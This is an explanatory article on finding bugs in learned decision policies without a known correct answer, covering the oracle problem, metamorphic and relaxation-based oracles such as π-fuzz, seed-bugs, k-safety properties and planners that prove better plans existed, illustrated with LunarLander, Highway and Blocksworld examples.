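# Finding bugs in learned decision policies when no correct answer is known

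## What counts as a bug when no correct answer is known?

Policy testing is the search for errors in programs that make a sequence of decisions. Such a program is called a *policy*, a rule that maps the current situation to the next action. Today the rule is usually a neural network that learned its behaviour by trial and error in a simulator, not from a programmer's instructions. Engineers train policies to steer simulated cars and aircraft, walk robots over rough ground, play games and solve logistics puzzles. In most situations nobody knows the best action, a problem that is less common in ordinary software testing, so testers can't compare the policy's choice with the right one. A bad result may not be the policy's fault either, since a car can crash because it was driven carelessly or because the traffic made the crash unavoidable.

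### Policies, states and runs

The standard description of such a task is the Markov decision process. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) lists its four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function that scores the agent's choices, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. A *state* is a full description of the situation in which the policy must act. For a moon lander, it would include the craft's position, speed and tilt, and the shape of the ground below. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so a tester can start the policy in a state without replaying the steps that might have led to it.

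A policy starts in some state and picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the policy picks again. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a *run*. The policy's network usually outputs a probability for each action, and testers turn this into a fixed rule by always taking the most probable one.

Policies run in a *simulator*, a program that takes a state and an action and returns a next state. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) requires only that the simulator also let the tester set the state and fix the source of randomness. Work in AI planning starts with more information, in the form of a written model that lists every action with its preconditions, effects and cost. Given such a model, a *planner* can search for a plan, a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The search may take far too long, though, whereas a trained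 network answers as soon as it receives the state. People train policies mostly for cases where planning is too slow, which limits what testers can check.

### The oracle problem

Testing a program means running it on an input and judging the resulting behaviour. A procedure that decides whether the behaviour is wrong is called a *test oracle*. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that researchers had spent nearly four decades on automating the choice of inputs, but far less effort on automating the decision about whether the outputs are right. Without an automatic oracle, a person has to inspect every result, and for some programs even a person cannot tell whether the result is right. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place", which nobody would have reason to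 write if the right output were already known.

The lack of a known correct answer to test against is called the *oracle problem*. Learned policies are a clear case, since anyone who already knew the best action in every state would not need to train a policy. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) still describes the problem as a central challenge in testing machine-learning components.

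In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed a way to find bugs without knowing the correct answer. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a road network. They ask it for the shortest path from c to a, and it returns one of length 34. On a large network, it is hard to check whether a shorter path exists. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest path from a to c must have the same length. So the tester runs the program again with the endpoints swapped. If the second path's length is not 34, the program is faulty.

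The sample program contains a realistic mistake. As it explores, it keeps a provisional distance to each point, but it overwrites that distance with the length of the newest route even when the old route was shorter. Starting from the other end changes the order of exploration, so the same mistake will most likely produce a different distance.

A *metamorphic relation* is a rule about how two outputs must be related when their inputs are related in a known way. Testing with such rules is called *metamorphic testing*. The relation has to be true of the problem, so the swapped test is useless in a network with one-way streets. Where the relation does hold, unequal lengths prove an error, but equal lengths don't prove the answers correct, because both may be wrong by the same amount.

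Policies need a different link between test cases, and Eniser and colleagues create one by making a task easier. If a policy gets through traffic safely but crashes when there is one fewer car on the road, it has made an error. But we need to define an error before we can judge whether such a method works.

### Why a crash is not a verdict

Counting failures, such as crashes in a word processor, is an obvious way to find bugs without a specification. Barr and colleagues call this kind of check an implicit oracle. It is less reliable for a policy than for a word processor, because a policy acts in a world it does not control.

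LunarLander, a standard test environment, shows the difference between avoidable and unavoidable crashes. A small craft starts above uneven ground with a random velocity. At each step the policy fires the bottom, left or right engine, or does nothing. It must land the craft on its legs, and if the body touches the ground, the craft has crashed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the craft is falling at 20 metres per second and its engine can slow it by at most 5 metres per second each second, after accounting for gravity. It needs $v^2/2a = 400/10 = 40$ metres to stop. A crash is therefore the policy's fault if the craft starts 60 metres up, but unavoidable if it starts 10 metres up. A crash can also become unavoidable during a run. If the policy idles while the craft falls from 60 metres to 30, it has made its mistake before the craft hits the ground.

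Eniser and colleagues tested a good lander policy, with an average reward of 175 out of a possible 200. They searched for alternatives in the test states where it failed, and found that at least half of the failures were unavoidable. Counting every crash as a bug would therefore have produced at least one false alarm for every real error.

Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025) report a more extreme case in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*. They generated sets of 10,000 tasks in which an agent must cross a grid without stepping into lava, and used an independent planner to check which tasks were possible. On average, about 6,800 had no safe route. Their unmodified agent made no errors on the others, so a plain failure count would have recorded thousands of errors, all of them false. This proportion doesn't estimate how often real tasks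 are infeasible, because the generator could place anything from no lava to a grid full of it. In the same study's aircraft collision-avoidance domain, only about 25 tasks in 10,000 were infeasible. A tester who only counts failures can't tell whether a domain has many infeasible tasks or few.

One remedy is to restrict the start states. *MDPFuzz* (2021), a tool that looks for crashes by altering the start state, allows only alterations that leave the state realistic and solvable. If the start state is solvable, a crash shows that the policy went wrong somewhere. The remedy therefore depends on checking solvability, which may be easy on an open road and hard on a crowded one.

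### A definition

Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, put the missing condition into the definition itself. For a situation to count as a bug, some other policy must do better in it. "Better" needs a measure, and they call this measure the *testing objective*. Write $V^\pi(s)$ for the value that the policy $\pi$ achieves when it starts from state $s$, and $V^*(s)$ for the best value that any policy could achieve from there. The state $s$ is a *bug* in $\pi$ if

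$$|V^\pi(s) - V^*(s)| > 0.$$

The quantity on the left is the *testing-objective gap*.

Suppose a delivery robot is in state $s$. Its policy produces a plan that uses 9 units of battery, when the most efficient plan uses 6. The 9-unit plan also goes through a corridor that the robot must never enter, while the 6-unit plan avoids it. For the cost objective, the value is the plan's cost, here its battery use, or infinity if the policy never reaches the goal. The other two objectives give 1 for success and 0 for failure.

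| Testing objective | Policy's value | Best value | Gap | Bug? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cost low | 9 | 6 | 3 | yes |
| Reach the goal | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Stay out of the corridor | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |

The last row is an *avoidable failure*, a failure that some other policy would have escaped from the same state. Steinmetz and colleagues observe that earlier work on failure testing checked only whether the policy scored 0, not whether another policy could have scored 1. The doomed lander no longer counts as a bug, because every policy scores 0 for avoiding a crash from that state. Under the cost objective, an unsolvable state has infinite cost for the tested policy and for every alternative. Subtracting one infinity from another is undefined, but the condition only requires checking whether the two values differ. They are equal, so the unsolvable state isn't a bug either.

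Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026), in *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, keep this definition with cost as the objective and sort the bugs into two kinds. A solvable state is a *qualitative* bug if the policy never reaches the goal from it, and a *quantitative* bug if the policy reaches the goal at a higher cost than necessary.

Whether a policy has bugs depends on the testing objective. In Gripper, a planning benchmark in which a robot carries balls between rooms, the policy that Steinmetz and colleagues tested reached the goal from every test state, so it had no goal-reaching bugs. But a tool for improving plans found more efficient ones for about 90% of the same states. Those inefficiencies count as bugs only if the extra trips matter. The testing objective need not match the training objective, and often it should not. A driving policy trains on both travel time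 and safety. It must avoid crashes, but nobody expects perfect travel times from it, and a test for them would probably report bugs almost everywhere. The size of the gap between the policy's result and a better one also helps set priorities, since a robot that wastes 3 units out of 9 deserves attention before one that wastes a tenth of a unit.

### Why the bug is a state and not an action

A programmer might expect the word "bug" to attach to a wrong decision. Steinmetz and colleagues attach it to a state, and they defend the choice with a tiny example. There are two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a goal $g$:

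$$g \xleftarrow{\;b\;} s_1 \overset{a}{\longleftrightarrow} s_2 \xrightarrow{\;b\;} g$$

Suppose there are two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$. In each, action $b$ leads straight to the goal and action $a$ leads to the other state. A policy is judged only on whether it reaches the goal, not on how many actions it takes. Choosing $a$ in $s_1$ is not a mistake, because the policy can then take $b$ in $s_2$ and still reach the goal. By the same reasoning, choosing $a$ in $s_2$ is not a mistake. But a policy that chooses $a$ in both states moves between them forever and never reaches the goal, even though each choice belongs to some optimal policy.

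A tester who examined the actions one at a time would pass the policy. Under the definition by states, both $s_1$ and $s_2$ are bugs, since the policy scores 0 where 1 was possible. Step-by-step checking fails here because it only establishes that the values of neighbouring states are consistent. It requires $s_1$ and $s_2$ to have the same value, which holds whether both are 1 or both are 0. This means the Bellman equation, which ties the value of a state to the values of its successors, has more than one solution. If every action cost one unit, the detour through $s_2$ would cost 2 and the direct step 1, so $a$ would be plainly wrong. But reaching a goal is one of the basic things to test for, so the definition has to handle actions that cost nothing.

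However, identifying a state $s$ as a bug does not locate the error. The policy's action in $s$ may be perfect, and the mistake may come twenty steps later. Sievers and colleagues prove that if any state on a run is a bug under the cost objective, then so is every earlier state of that run. Suppose the robot's 9-unit plan begins with an action that costs 2, and the remaining actions cost 7 when 4 would be enough. A plan costing 2 + 4 = 6 was then available from the start, so the start state is a bug as well. Because one late error can make every state before it a bug, the number of bug states does not measure the number of mistakes. The single decision after which an avoidable failure becomes unavoidable is called a *fault*, and finding it is a separate task.

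### What chance changes

In the examples so far, each policy has exactly one possible run from each state. But many environments are random, so the thrust of the lander's engine may vary, or other cars may come and go. Eniser and colleagues therefore count a state as a bug if the policy's probability of failing from it is higher than the lowest probability any policy could achieve. Suppose the lowest achievable crash rate from a state is 10%. The state is a bug if the policy crashes in 30% of runs, but not if it crashes in 10%, because those crashes are due to chance.

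Estimating probabilities takes a lot of computation. The same researchers ran the policy 50 times from a state to estimate each one. A method that takes less computation is to fix the *random seed*, the starting number from which a simulator derives all its random events. The same actions from the same state then always lead to the same result. A *seed-bug* is a run that fails under one fixed seed, although some other policy would have succeeded from the same state under the same seed.

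A seed-bug is not necessarily a bug. For example, an obstacle might block the left lane of a road in 1% of runs and the right lane in 50%. If the policy goes left under a seed where only the left lane is blocked, the run is a seed-bug because another policy would have got through. Going left was still the correct choice given the information available beforehand, and changing the policy to go right would make it crash far more often.

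For the lander, 98% of the seed-bugs that Eniser and colleagues found with their basic oracle were also bugs when they compared failure rates over 50 runs, so false alarms from using a single seed were rare. Missed bugs are the bigger problem. Highway, a simplified two-lane driving task, was the only one of their three environments in which they could compute exact verdicts. Its test states contained about 589 bugs on average, but only about 80 seed-bugs. Much of the difference came from states that the policy happened to survive under the one seed they tried. Testing with more seeds would find some of these missed bugs but take more computing time.

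*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also fixes the randomness by pairing the state in each test case with a key that determines every random event. However, its oracle only checks whether the run met a failure criterion, so the failures it reports are only candidate seed-bugs until someone produces an alternative that succeeds.

### What it takes to confirm a bug

Applying the definition exactly requires knowing $V^*(s)$, the best that any policy could do from state $s$. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023) state in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* that deciding whether a state is a bug is therefore as hard as optimal planning, the computation that people train policies to avoid. Exact tests are still possible for some tasks. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, which tests language models' explanations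 of policies, gets its verdicts from a model checker, a program that computes exact properties of a formal model. Where the state space is too large for that, testers settle for oracles that confirm some bugs and give no verdict on the rest.

Such an oracle is *sound* if everything it reports is a real bug. Barr and colleagues instead call an oracle sound if its approvals are always right.

A bug needs a *witness*: a plan, a run or another policy that does better from the same state. Nobody has to know the optimum. If the robot's policy spends 9 units and someone finds a plan for 7, then the best plan costs at most 7, the state is a bug, and the gap is at least 2. (It is really 3, which makes no difference to the verdict.)

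Steinmetz and colleagues asked whether a method that needs less computation would be enough. Planning research offers many quick ways to compute optimistic bounds, which are costs that no plan can go below. Suppose one of these shows that no plan costs less than 5. The optimum then lies between 5 and 9, and if it is 9, the policy made no mistake. An optimistic bound of 9 would prove this, but an optimistic bound can never confirm a bug. They also proved that comparing the bounds for one state with those for another adds nothing. Whenever such a comparison confirms a bug, the tester already has a pessimistic bound lower than the policy's cost on that state, and this bound is in effect a better plan.

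The proof applies only to bounds, and other kinds of knowledge can get around it. If a policy succeeds in a harder state, then some policy can succeed in the easier one, even if nobody specifies how. *Gimitest* (2026), a testing tool for learned policies, uses this reasoning to define bugs in its metamorphic tests. A test case reveals a bug if the policy solves it but fails an easier version. In a task where the policy must balance a pole on a moving cart, the easier version starts with the pole closer to upright, and the tool found more than 100 such bugs. This definition is narrower than the gap between $V^\pi$ and $V^*$, because a policy that fails both versions may have erred in each, and the comparison would detect neither error.

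When a sound oracle reports no bug, that can therefore be very weak evidence that there is none. In the VisitAll benchmark, a robot has to visit the squares of a grid. It can always undo a move, so every state is solvable, and every state from which the policy failed was a bug. Steinmetz and colleagues tried an oracle that looks two actions ahead and then lets the policy continue from there. Its *recall*, the share of test states that an oracle reports as bugs, was 19.8% among the states that the policy failed to solve. In Transport, a delivery benchmark where every state is also solvable, the same oracle reached 97.8%.

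Showing that a failure was unavoidable is even harder, because it requires ruling out every possible plan. When heuristic search finds no plan, Mehta and colleagues run a breadth-first search, which tries shorter action sequences before longer ones. They set a time limit of an hour and a half for each task. This is probably enough for a small grid, but in a larger domain some of the tasks classified as infeasible may only be difficult.

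### The order of work

Testing begins with a pool of states. Steinmetz and colleagues generate theirs by *fuzzing*, in this case by taking random walks from states they already have, and they skip any action whose result they can easily show to be unsolvable. The oracles then check the pool and confirm the bugs they can. This is slow. With networks that take a fifth of a second or more for each decision, a meaningful result took hours. The next step is to find the faulty decision, and the last is to repair the policy, for instance by training it further on its bug states.

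An example from Mehta and colleagues shows why repair should wait for confirmation. A warehouse robot keeps failing to bring packages from the counter to the storage area. Its model may leave out the slippery tiles, in which case a better model and more training may fix the problem. Or a pallet may be blocking every route, in which case more training won't help until someone moves the pallet.

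## How can two runs of the same policy expose a bug?

Eniser and colleagues built a test oracle that compares two runs of the same policy. They argue that if the policy succeeds from a harder state, its failure from an easier one was avoidable and is therefore a bug. Using the oracle requires a precise definition of "easier", but not knowledge of the best action in either state.

### The argument

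A state $t$ *relaxes* a state $s$ if, for every policy started from $s$, there is a policy started from $t$ that succeeds under every random seed where the first policy succeeds.

For example, in Highway, the simplified driving task, the road has two lanes, with fast cars on the left and slow ones on the right. These cars keep their lane and speed. The policy can change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing, and it must reach the end of the road without a collision. Let $s$ be a state with three cars ahead, and let $t$ be the same state with one of them removed. Any decisions that avoid all three cars also avoid the remaining two, so $t$ relaxes $s$.

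Now write $P(\pi, s)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ fails from $s$, and $P^*(s)$ for the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve from there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the policy crashes in 10% of runs from $s$ but in 30% of runs from $t$. Then

$$P(\pi,t) \;>\; P(\pi,s) \;\ge\; P^*(s) \;\ge\; P^*(t).$$

The tester observes the first inequality, 30% against 10%. The middle one holds because no policy fails less often than the best one. The last one holds because, under the relaxation, the best policy for $s$ has a counterpart for $t$ that fails no more often. Some policy therefore crashes in at most 10% of runs from $t$, while the tested policy crashes in 30%, so $t$ is a bug. The tester can conclude this without knowing either optimum.

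The proof is shorter with a single fixed seed. If the run from $s$ succeeds, the relaxation guarantees that some policy succeeds from $t$ under the same seed. If the tested policy fails from $t$ under that seed, its run is a seed-bug. In Highway, the actions recorded on the busier road would also have worked on the emptier one, so the tester already has a sequence of actions that avoids the failure.

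The comparison exposes a bug only when the policy fails in the easier situation and succeeds in the harder one. If it succeeds with two cars ahead and crashes with three, the situation with three cars may be one that no driver could survive.

In an environment without randomness, every state is either solvable or not, and $t$ relaxes $s$ whenever $t$ is solvable or $s$ is unsolvable. Two solvable states therefore relax each other even if they look nothing alike. This is an oddly loose meaning of "easier", but it is enough for the proof, which only requires that success from $s$ guarantees that $t$ is solvable.

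### From the argument to a testing tool

Eniser and colleagues turned the argument into a tool called π-fuzz. The tester gives it the policy network, a simulator, and a few operations that make a state easier or harder. The researchers wrote these operations by hand for three environments:

| Environment | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | remove a car ahead | add a car at a safe distance |
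| LunarLander | lower the ground | raise the ground |
| BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot crossing rough terrain | smooth the terrain | roughen it |

Writing such operations takes little expertise. In other tasks, a tester could add fuel, postpone a deadline or widen a time window. Eisenhut and colleagues later showed how to compute suitable relations from a planning model.

One of the tool's three oracles, the *bug oracle*, creates a harder version of a test state and estimates how often the policy fails from each. If the policy fails less often from the harder version, the test state is a bug. Otherwise the oracle tries another harder version, up to 500 in all.

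The *basic seed-bug oracle* does the same with single runs. It applies only if the policy fails from the test state under the chosen seed. It then runs the policy on up to 500 harder versions of that state under the same seed and reports a seed-bug as soon as one run succeeds.

If the policy succeeds from the test state, the *extended seed-bug oracle* creates up to 500 easier versions of that state and reports every one on which the policy fails.

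Large changes are unlikely to expose a bug. If the policy crashes in moderate traffic, it will probably crash in a jam too, so a much harder version is unlikely to produce the success that would expose a bug. Similarly, if the policy succeeds, it is unlikely to fail in a much easier version. Eniser and colleagues therefore recommend small changes, and their tool applies only one operation at a time.

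A fuzzer builds a pool of test states through short random walks. Each walk starts from a state already in the pool 80% of the time, and from a fresh start state otherwise. Walks last up to 3 steps in Highway, where random driving soon ends in a crash, and up to 25 in the other two environments. The fuzzer draws actions from the policy's output probabilities in one walk out of five and picks them uniformly at random in the rest. It adds a new state to the pool only if the state is far enough, in Euclidean distance, from every state already there.

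These settings had a large effect on LunarLander. With purely random walks, the basic oracle found 22.5 seed-bugs on average. Letting the policy guide a fifth of the walks raised this to 59.1, because random engine firing quickly puts the craft in states from which no policy could land it, and failure there is not a bug. Dropping the distance requirement raised the count to 336.2, but the bugs were closer together. The requirement also slows the search. Enişer's doctoral thesis, *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models* (2025), which includes a further round of these experiments, reports about 82 seconds for each new LunarLander state with the requirement and 4 milliseconds without it.

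### What the experiments found

Eniser and colleagues tested one trained policy in each environment, running each test eight times for 24 hours. For Highway, they obtained exact verdicts by exploring every possible course of events from a state. The table gives the average number of bugs found in Highway by the end of a test, along with the figures from the thesis.

| Check | 2022 paper | 2025 thesis |
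|---|---|---|
| Bugs, exact | 588.7 | 650.1 |
| Bugs, relaxation oracle | 553.2 | 631.6 |
| Seed-bugs, exact | 79.8 | 82.0 |
| Seed-bugs, basic relaxation oracle | 71.2 | 73.5 |
| Seed-bugs, "do not change the decision" rule | 40.3 | 38.5 |

In the 2022 experiments on Highway, the relaxation oracles reported 94% as many bugs as the exact check and 89% as many seed-bugs. This is a strong result for a method without access to the best policy, but Highway is a small environment that the researchers built themselves.

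In LunarLander, the policy failed from far more test states than the basic oracle reported, partly because at least half of those failures were unavoidable. The researchers established this with a depth-first search, which follows one sequence of actions to its end before trying the next, and allowed 15 minutes for each state. Of the undecided failures, some may be real bugs that the oracle missed, and in others the search may have run out of time. The high success rate in Highway therefore may not hold for LunarLander.

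Enişer found that fixing the seed saves time. The basic seed-bug oracle took 0.6 seconds per LunarLander state, while the bug oracle took 10.1 seconds. A combined version, which looks for a seed-bug first and estimates failure rates only when it finds one, took 1.4 seconds. It works well for LunarLander, where the two full oracles found similar numbers of bugs, but it misses most bugs in Highway, where few show up under a single seed.

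The extended oracle produced the largest totals, about 16,000 seed-bugs in Highway and 17,000 in LunarLander. A single test state can contribute hundreds of these, each with a slightly different change, so the totals are a poor measure of how many distinct mistakes the policy makes.

### Why compare whole runs and not single actions?

Metamorphic testing of driving software usually compares single decisions. One common relation requires the car to slow down by 25% when the tester adds rain to the scene. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to extract such relations from traffic rules. If a traffic rule calls for slowing down, the driving model's predicted speed for the altered scene must fall below a set bound. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) lists similar relations, in which the car should slow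 down at night, in rain, or when a pedestrian appears at the roadside.

Each of these relations contains part of the correct answer. Traffic law supplies that part for cars, but no comparable rulebook covers which engine a lander should fire. The rules also have exceptions. A car already crawling behind a truck doesn't need to slow down further when it starts to rain, but the test would report an error if it didn't. *AutoMT* had three experts review all the extracted relations to check that they matched the traffic rules.

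A relaxation contains no such answer. It says that fewer cars can't make safe driving impossible, and leaves open what the driver should do.

Eniser and colleagues compared the two approaches with a simple action rule. Under this rule, a policy that succeeds on a harder state should choose the same first action on the easier one. The rule can raise false alarms because two different actions may both be safe. It also misses errors when the policy starts with the same action in both states but goes wrong later. Excluding false alarms, the rule found only about half of Highway's seed-bugs. Similarly, in experiments with *MDPFuzz*, a single inconsistent prediction seldom led to a dangerous state such as a collision.

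Relations over single actions can still be useful if the tester doesn't assume that they are correct. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) treat them as guesses to test. Their tool, LEGIBLE, first extracts rules from the policy's behaviour. In Pac-Man, one rule is to go north when there is a pellet to the north, no wall to the north or west, and a ghost to the west. The tool then uses symmetries the tester has described to extend the rule to related situations, such as the same scene facing another direction. It then makes the policy follow the new rule and measures the reward. If the reward rises, the policy had failed to apply in one situation what it had learned in another. The guided policy is then a witness, but only for average performance, since the comparison doesn't identify the states in which the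 original policy did worse. Tappler and colleagues found weaknesses of this kind in all eleven environments they tried.

Comparing whole runs can still raise false alarms if one state isn't really easier than the other. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with MDPMORPH* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses nine general relations, some of which require similar starts to lead to similar runs, so someone has to set thresholds for how similar they must be. The paper's tool can learn these thresholds by comparing the trained policy with deliberately damaged copies, setting them so that the undamaged policy raises no alarm. The relations caught 84% of the damaged copies on average. But this method assumes that the original policy is correct, so thresholds learned this way can only detect faults in later versions of it. Li and colleagues also warn of false alarms when a system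 doesn't meet the assumptions behind the relations. A relaxation needs no threshold, because any drop in performance on the easier state is an error.

### Where the argument can fail

The oracle's biggest gap, as already noted, is that it misses errors the policy makes in both versions. Even a good policy can pass this way if it has one large weakness. Suppose a driving policy crashes whenever a slow car blocks the right lane. Adding a car somewhere else leaves the blockage in place, so the policy crashes on the harder versions too and the oracle reports nothing. The advice to make small changes worsens this problem, because a slightly changed scenario tends to stay inside the region where the policy fails. The oracle detects inconsistency, so it works best on policies that usually succeed.

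The relation must also be true. Removing a car from Highway is safe because the remaining cars never react. In real traffic, a slow car may be holding back a fast one, so removing it can create a new danger. A crash would then not prove that the policy has a bug, which makes real driving software harder to test this way. The simulator's code can cause a similar problem. If it draws one random number for each car, removing a car may change the numbers the others get, so the two runs can have different events even with the same seed.

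A mistake in the other direction does less harm. If a tester adds a car so close that a crash becomes unavoidable, the policy fails on the harder version and the tester has only wasted a comparison.

The Cart Pole test in *Gimitest* shows how hard it can be to tell whether a relation holds. The test treats a start as easier when the pole is closer to upright, and most of the bugs it found had large or negative starting angles and positions. But a smaller angle isn't always easier. If a pole leans left while swinging quickly to the right, starting it closer to upright with the same swing will make it overshoot further.

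These reports are probably still correct, for a different reason. Cart Pole's physics involves no randomness, so the loose form of the definition applies, and a report is false only if the supposedly easier start can't be solved at all. That is unlikely for a nearly upright pole moving at moderate speed. The same reasoning applies to BipedalWalker, which is also deterministic. The motor forces that carry a robot over bumps might trip it on smooth ground, but the report is still correct if some other set of forces would get it across.

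Luck is another concern when the tool compares failure rates, because the proof requires exact probabilities but the tool estimates them from 50 runs and counts any difference, however small, as a bug. Luck does no harm under a fixed seed, because even a lucky success from the harder state proves that some policy could have succeeded from the easier state under that seed.

Suppose the best possible crash rate is 10%, both for a test state and for its harder versions, and the policy achieves it everywhere, so the test state is not a bug. The policy will crash in about five of 50 runs from the test state, but in 50 runs from a harder version it will crash four times or fewer about 43% of the time by chance. With up to 500 attempts, the test state will almost certainly be falsely reported as a bug. This can happen only in states where even the best policy sometimes fails, because a single crash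 proves a bug wherever the best policy never fails. Eniser and colleagues leave statistical confidence bounds to future work. Without them, the seed-bug oracles have the stronger guarantee, though for a weaker kind of bug. The finding that 98% of LunarLander's reported seed-bugs were also bugs relies on the same estimates, so that figure is approximate too.

### Several runs as one property

Relaxation is one example of a broader kind of requirement that can only be checked by comparing runs. If a bank's model refuses someone a loan, it should also refuse the same person on a lower income, and checking this takes two runs. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2023) calls a requirement that compares $k$ runs a *k-safety property* and introduces NOMOS, a language for writing such properties. The tester states how to derive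 one input from another, how to run the model, and how the outputs must compare. The software then generates and runs the tests.

For LunarLander, the property takes a start state and makes a second one with lower ground. The policy attempts ten landings from each, using the same ten seeds for both, and must land at least as often on the lower ground. This is a 20-safety property because it compares 20 runs. If the policy lands less often on the lower ground, then under at least one seed it landed on the higher ground and crashed on the lower. Every violation therefore contains a seed-bug, provided that lower ground really is no harder to land on. The test can still miss a seed-bug, because if the policy loses one landing on the lower ground but gains another under a different seed, the totals match and the test passes.

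Enişer reports results from 5,000 tests of each property, with start states from a π-fuzz pool. The numbers are averages over ten repetitions.

| Change to the start state | Violations in 5,000 tests |
|---|---|
| LunarLander, lower ground | 124.5 |
| LunarLander, higher ground | 3,334.5 |
| BipedalWalker, smoother terrain | 290.5 |
| BipedalWalker, rougher terrain | 153.0 |

The two LunarLander tests check the same relation from opposite directions, but one produced almost 27 times as many violations as the other. In two tests out of three, the policy landed more often after the tester raised the ground. This is strange for a policy whose average reward of about 200 is close to the best possible. It may reveal a real weakness, but it could also happen because raising the ground sometimes makes landing easier. Replaying some of the successful landings over the original ground would help distinguish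 these explanations.

The NOMOS language takes the tester's property as given, so it can't determine whether a violation is a bug. Some properties follow from the structure of the task, as with the cars in Highway, and violating one of these proves a bug. Others are only reasonable expectations, such as that a hotel review with more complaints should not get a more positive rating, so a person needs to look at the violation.

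Such tests are also slow for policies, because each run calls the network at every step. The LunarLander tests took up to 2.5 hours and the BipedalWalker tests up to 13 hours, compared with at most 20 minutes for neural networks that classify images, speech or text. *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models* (Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) extends NOMOS to find violations with fewer calls to the model.

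## How can a planner prove that a better decision existed?

A planner can reveal errors that a comparison of two runs of the same policy misses because the policy makes them in both. The planner searches for its own plan, starting from the same state as the policy. If it finds a plan that does better, that plan is a witness that the state is a bug, meaning that the policy could have done better from there.

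### A planning task and a wasteful policy

Classical planning covers tasks in which every action has only one possible result. Steinmetz and colleagues describe such a task with a set of variables, a start state that gives each variable a value, a goal that fixes some of the values, and a list of actions with their preconditions, effects and costs. In Blocksworld, a benchmark in which a robot arm stacks blocks, each block can have a variable whose value is what the block stands on. The arm moves one block at a time. It can't move a block that has another on top of it, or put a block on one that is already covered.

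Take three blocks, with C on top of A, and A and B on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C, and each move costs 1. A policy that goes straight for the first half of the goal might do this:

1. Move C to the table.
2. Move A onto B.
3. Move A back to the table.
4. Move B onto C.
5. Move A onto B.

The second move achieves "A on B" too early. B still has to go onto C, so the policy must take A off again. A planner would find the three-move plan that leaves out moves 2 and 3. No plan is shorter, since each of the three blocks has to move at least once.

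To use a planner as an oracle, the tester runs the policy from a state, adds up the cost, and gives the planner the same state. If the planner finds a plan with a lower cost, that plan proves that a better decision existed. If the policy never reaches the goal, any plan that reaches it is enough proof. If the planner runs out of time or returns a plan whose cost is no lower, the test is inconclusive.

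Eisenhut and colleagues tried this with several planners, including A* and enforced hill climbing, allowing up to 30 minutes per state. A* returns an optimal plan if it finishes, while enforced hill climbing keeps moving to states that look closer to the goal and accepts the first plan it finds. In the delivery benchmark Transport, A* confirmed 34.4% of all test states as bugs and hill climbing confirmed 17.4%. The researchers also combined such searches with automatically computed relations between states.

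### Why bounds on the best cost are not enough

Quick bounds on the best cost can't replace the search for a better plan, as the Blocksworld example shows. At least two moves are necessary (an optimistic bound), because neither half of the goal holds at the start and one move can achieve only one half. Six moves are always enough (a pessimistic bound), because putting every block on the table and then building the tower takes at most two moves per block. The best cost is therefore between 2 and 6, and the policy's cost is 5, so these bounds don't settle whether the policy made a mistake.

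Now suppose someone finds a four-move plan, which lowers the pessimistic bound $H(s)$ to 4. The costs then lie on a number line like this:

$$\underbrace{3}_{V^*(s)} \;<\; \underbrace{4}_{H(s)} \;<\; \underbrace{5}_{V^\pi(s)}$$

If a policy takes five moves to reach the goal from state $s$ and a planner finds a plan that takes four, the tester knows that the policy wasted at least one move, even without knowing that the optimum $V^*(s)$ is three. An optimistic bound can't prove this because it may be lower than $V^*(s)$. With a bound of two, the difference from the policy's five moves is three, which is more than the two moves the policy actually wasted. That difference would still be three if five moves were the best possible.

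Comparing two states looks more promising. Suppose the policy needs 10 moves from a state $s_0$ and 16 from a state $s$. An optimistic bound shows that the best plan from $s_0$ needs at least 8 moves, and a pessimistic bound shows that the best plan from $s$ needs at most 12. The best plan from $s$ is therefore at most 4 moves longer than the best plan from $s_0$, but the policy takes 6 more moves from $s$ than from $s_0$, so it must be wasting moves from $s$.

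This reasoning is correct, but unnecessary. The tester already knew that 12 moves were enough from $s$ and that the policy used 16. The proof by Steinmetz and colleagues that this always happens is short. For costs, with $h$ as the optimistic bound, every confirmation of this kind requires

$$V^\pi(s) - V^\pi(s_0) \;>\; H(s) - h(s_0).$$

Moving the terms around gives

$$V^\pi(s) \;>\; H(s) + \big(V^\pi(s_0) - h(s_0)\big) \;\ge\; H(s).$$

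The expression in brackets can't be negative, because no policy can have a cost below an optimistic bound. The pessimistic bound for $s$ is therefore already lower than the policy's cost. The same holds when the testing objective is a reward to maximise, and in random environments if the tester knows the policy's value exactly.

The theorem also allows knowledge other than relaxations, such as the best value for some states or the fact that every state in a domain is solvable. Optimistic bounds can also speed up the search for a better plan, though the evidence is still the plan itself. If a partial plan has used three moves and needs at least two more, it can't beat a policy that needs five, so the planner can drop it.

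### Improving the policy's own plan

A tester looking for a better plan can often start from the one the policy produced. Steinmetz and colleagues gave these plans to Aras, a program that tries to reduce the cost of an existing plan. *Action Elimination and Plan Neighborhood Graph Search* (Nakhost and Müller, 2010) describes the two methods that Aras combines.

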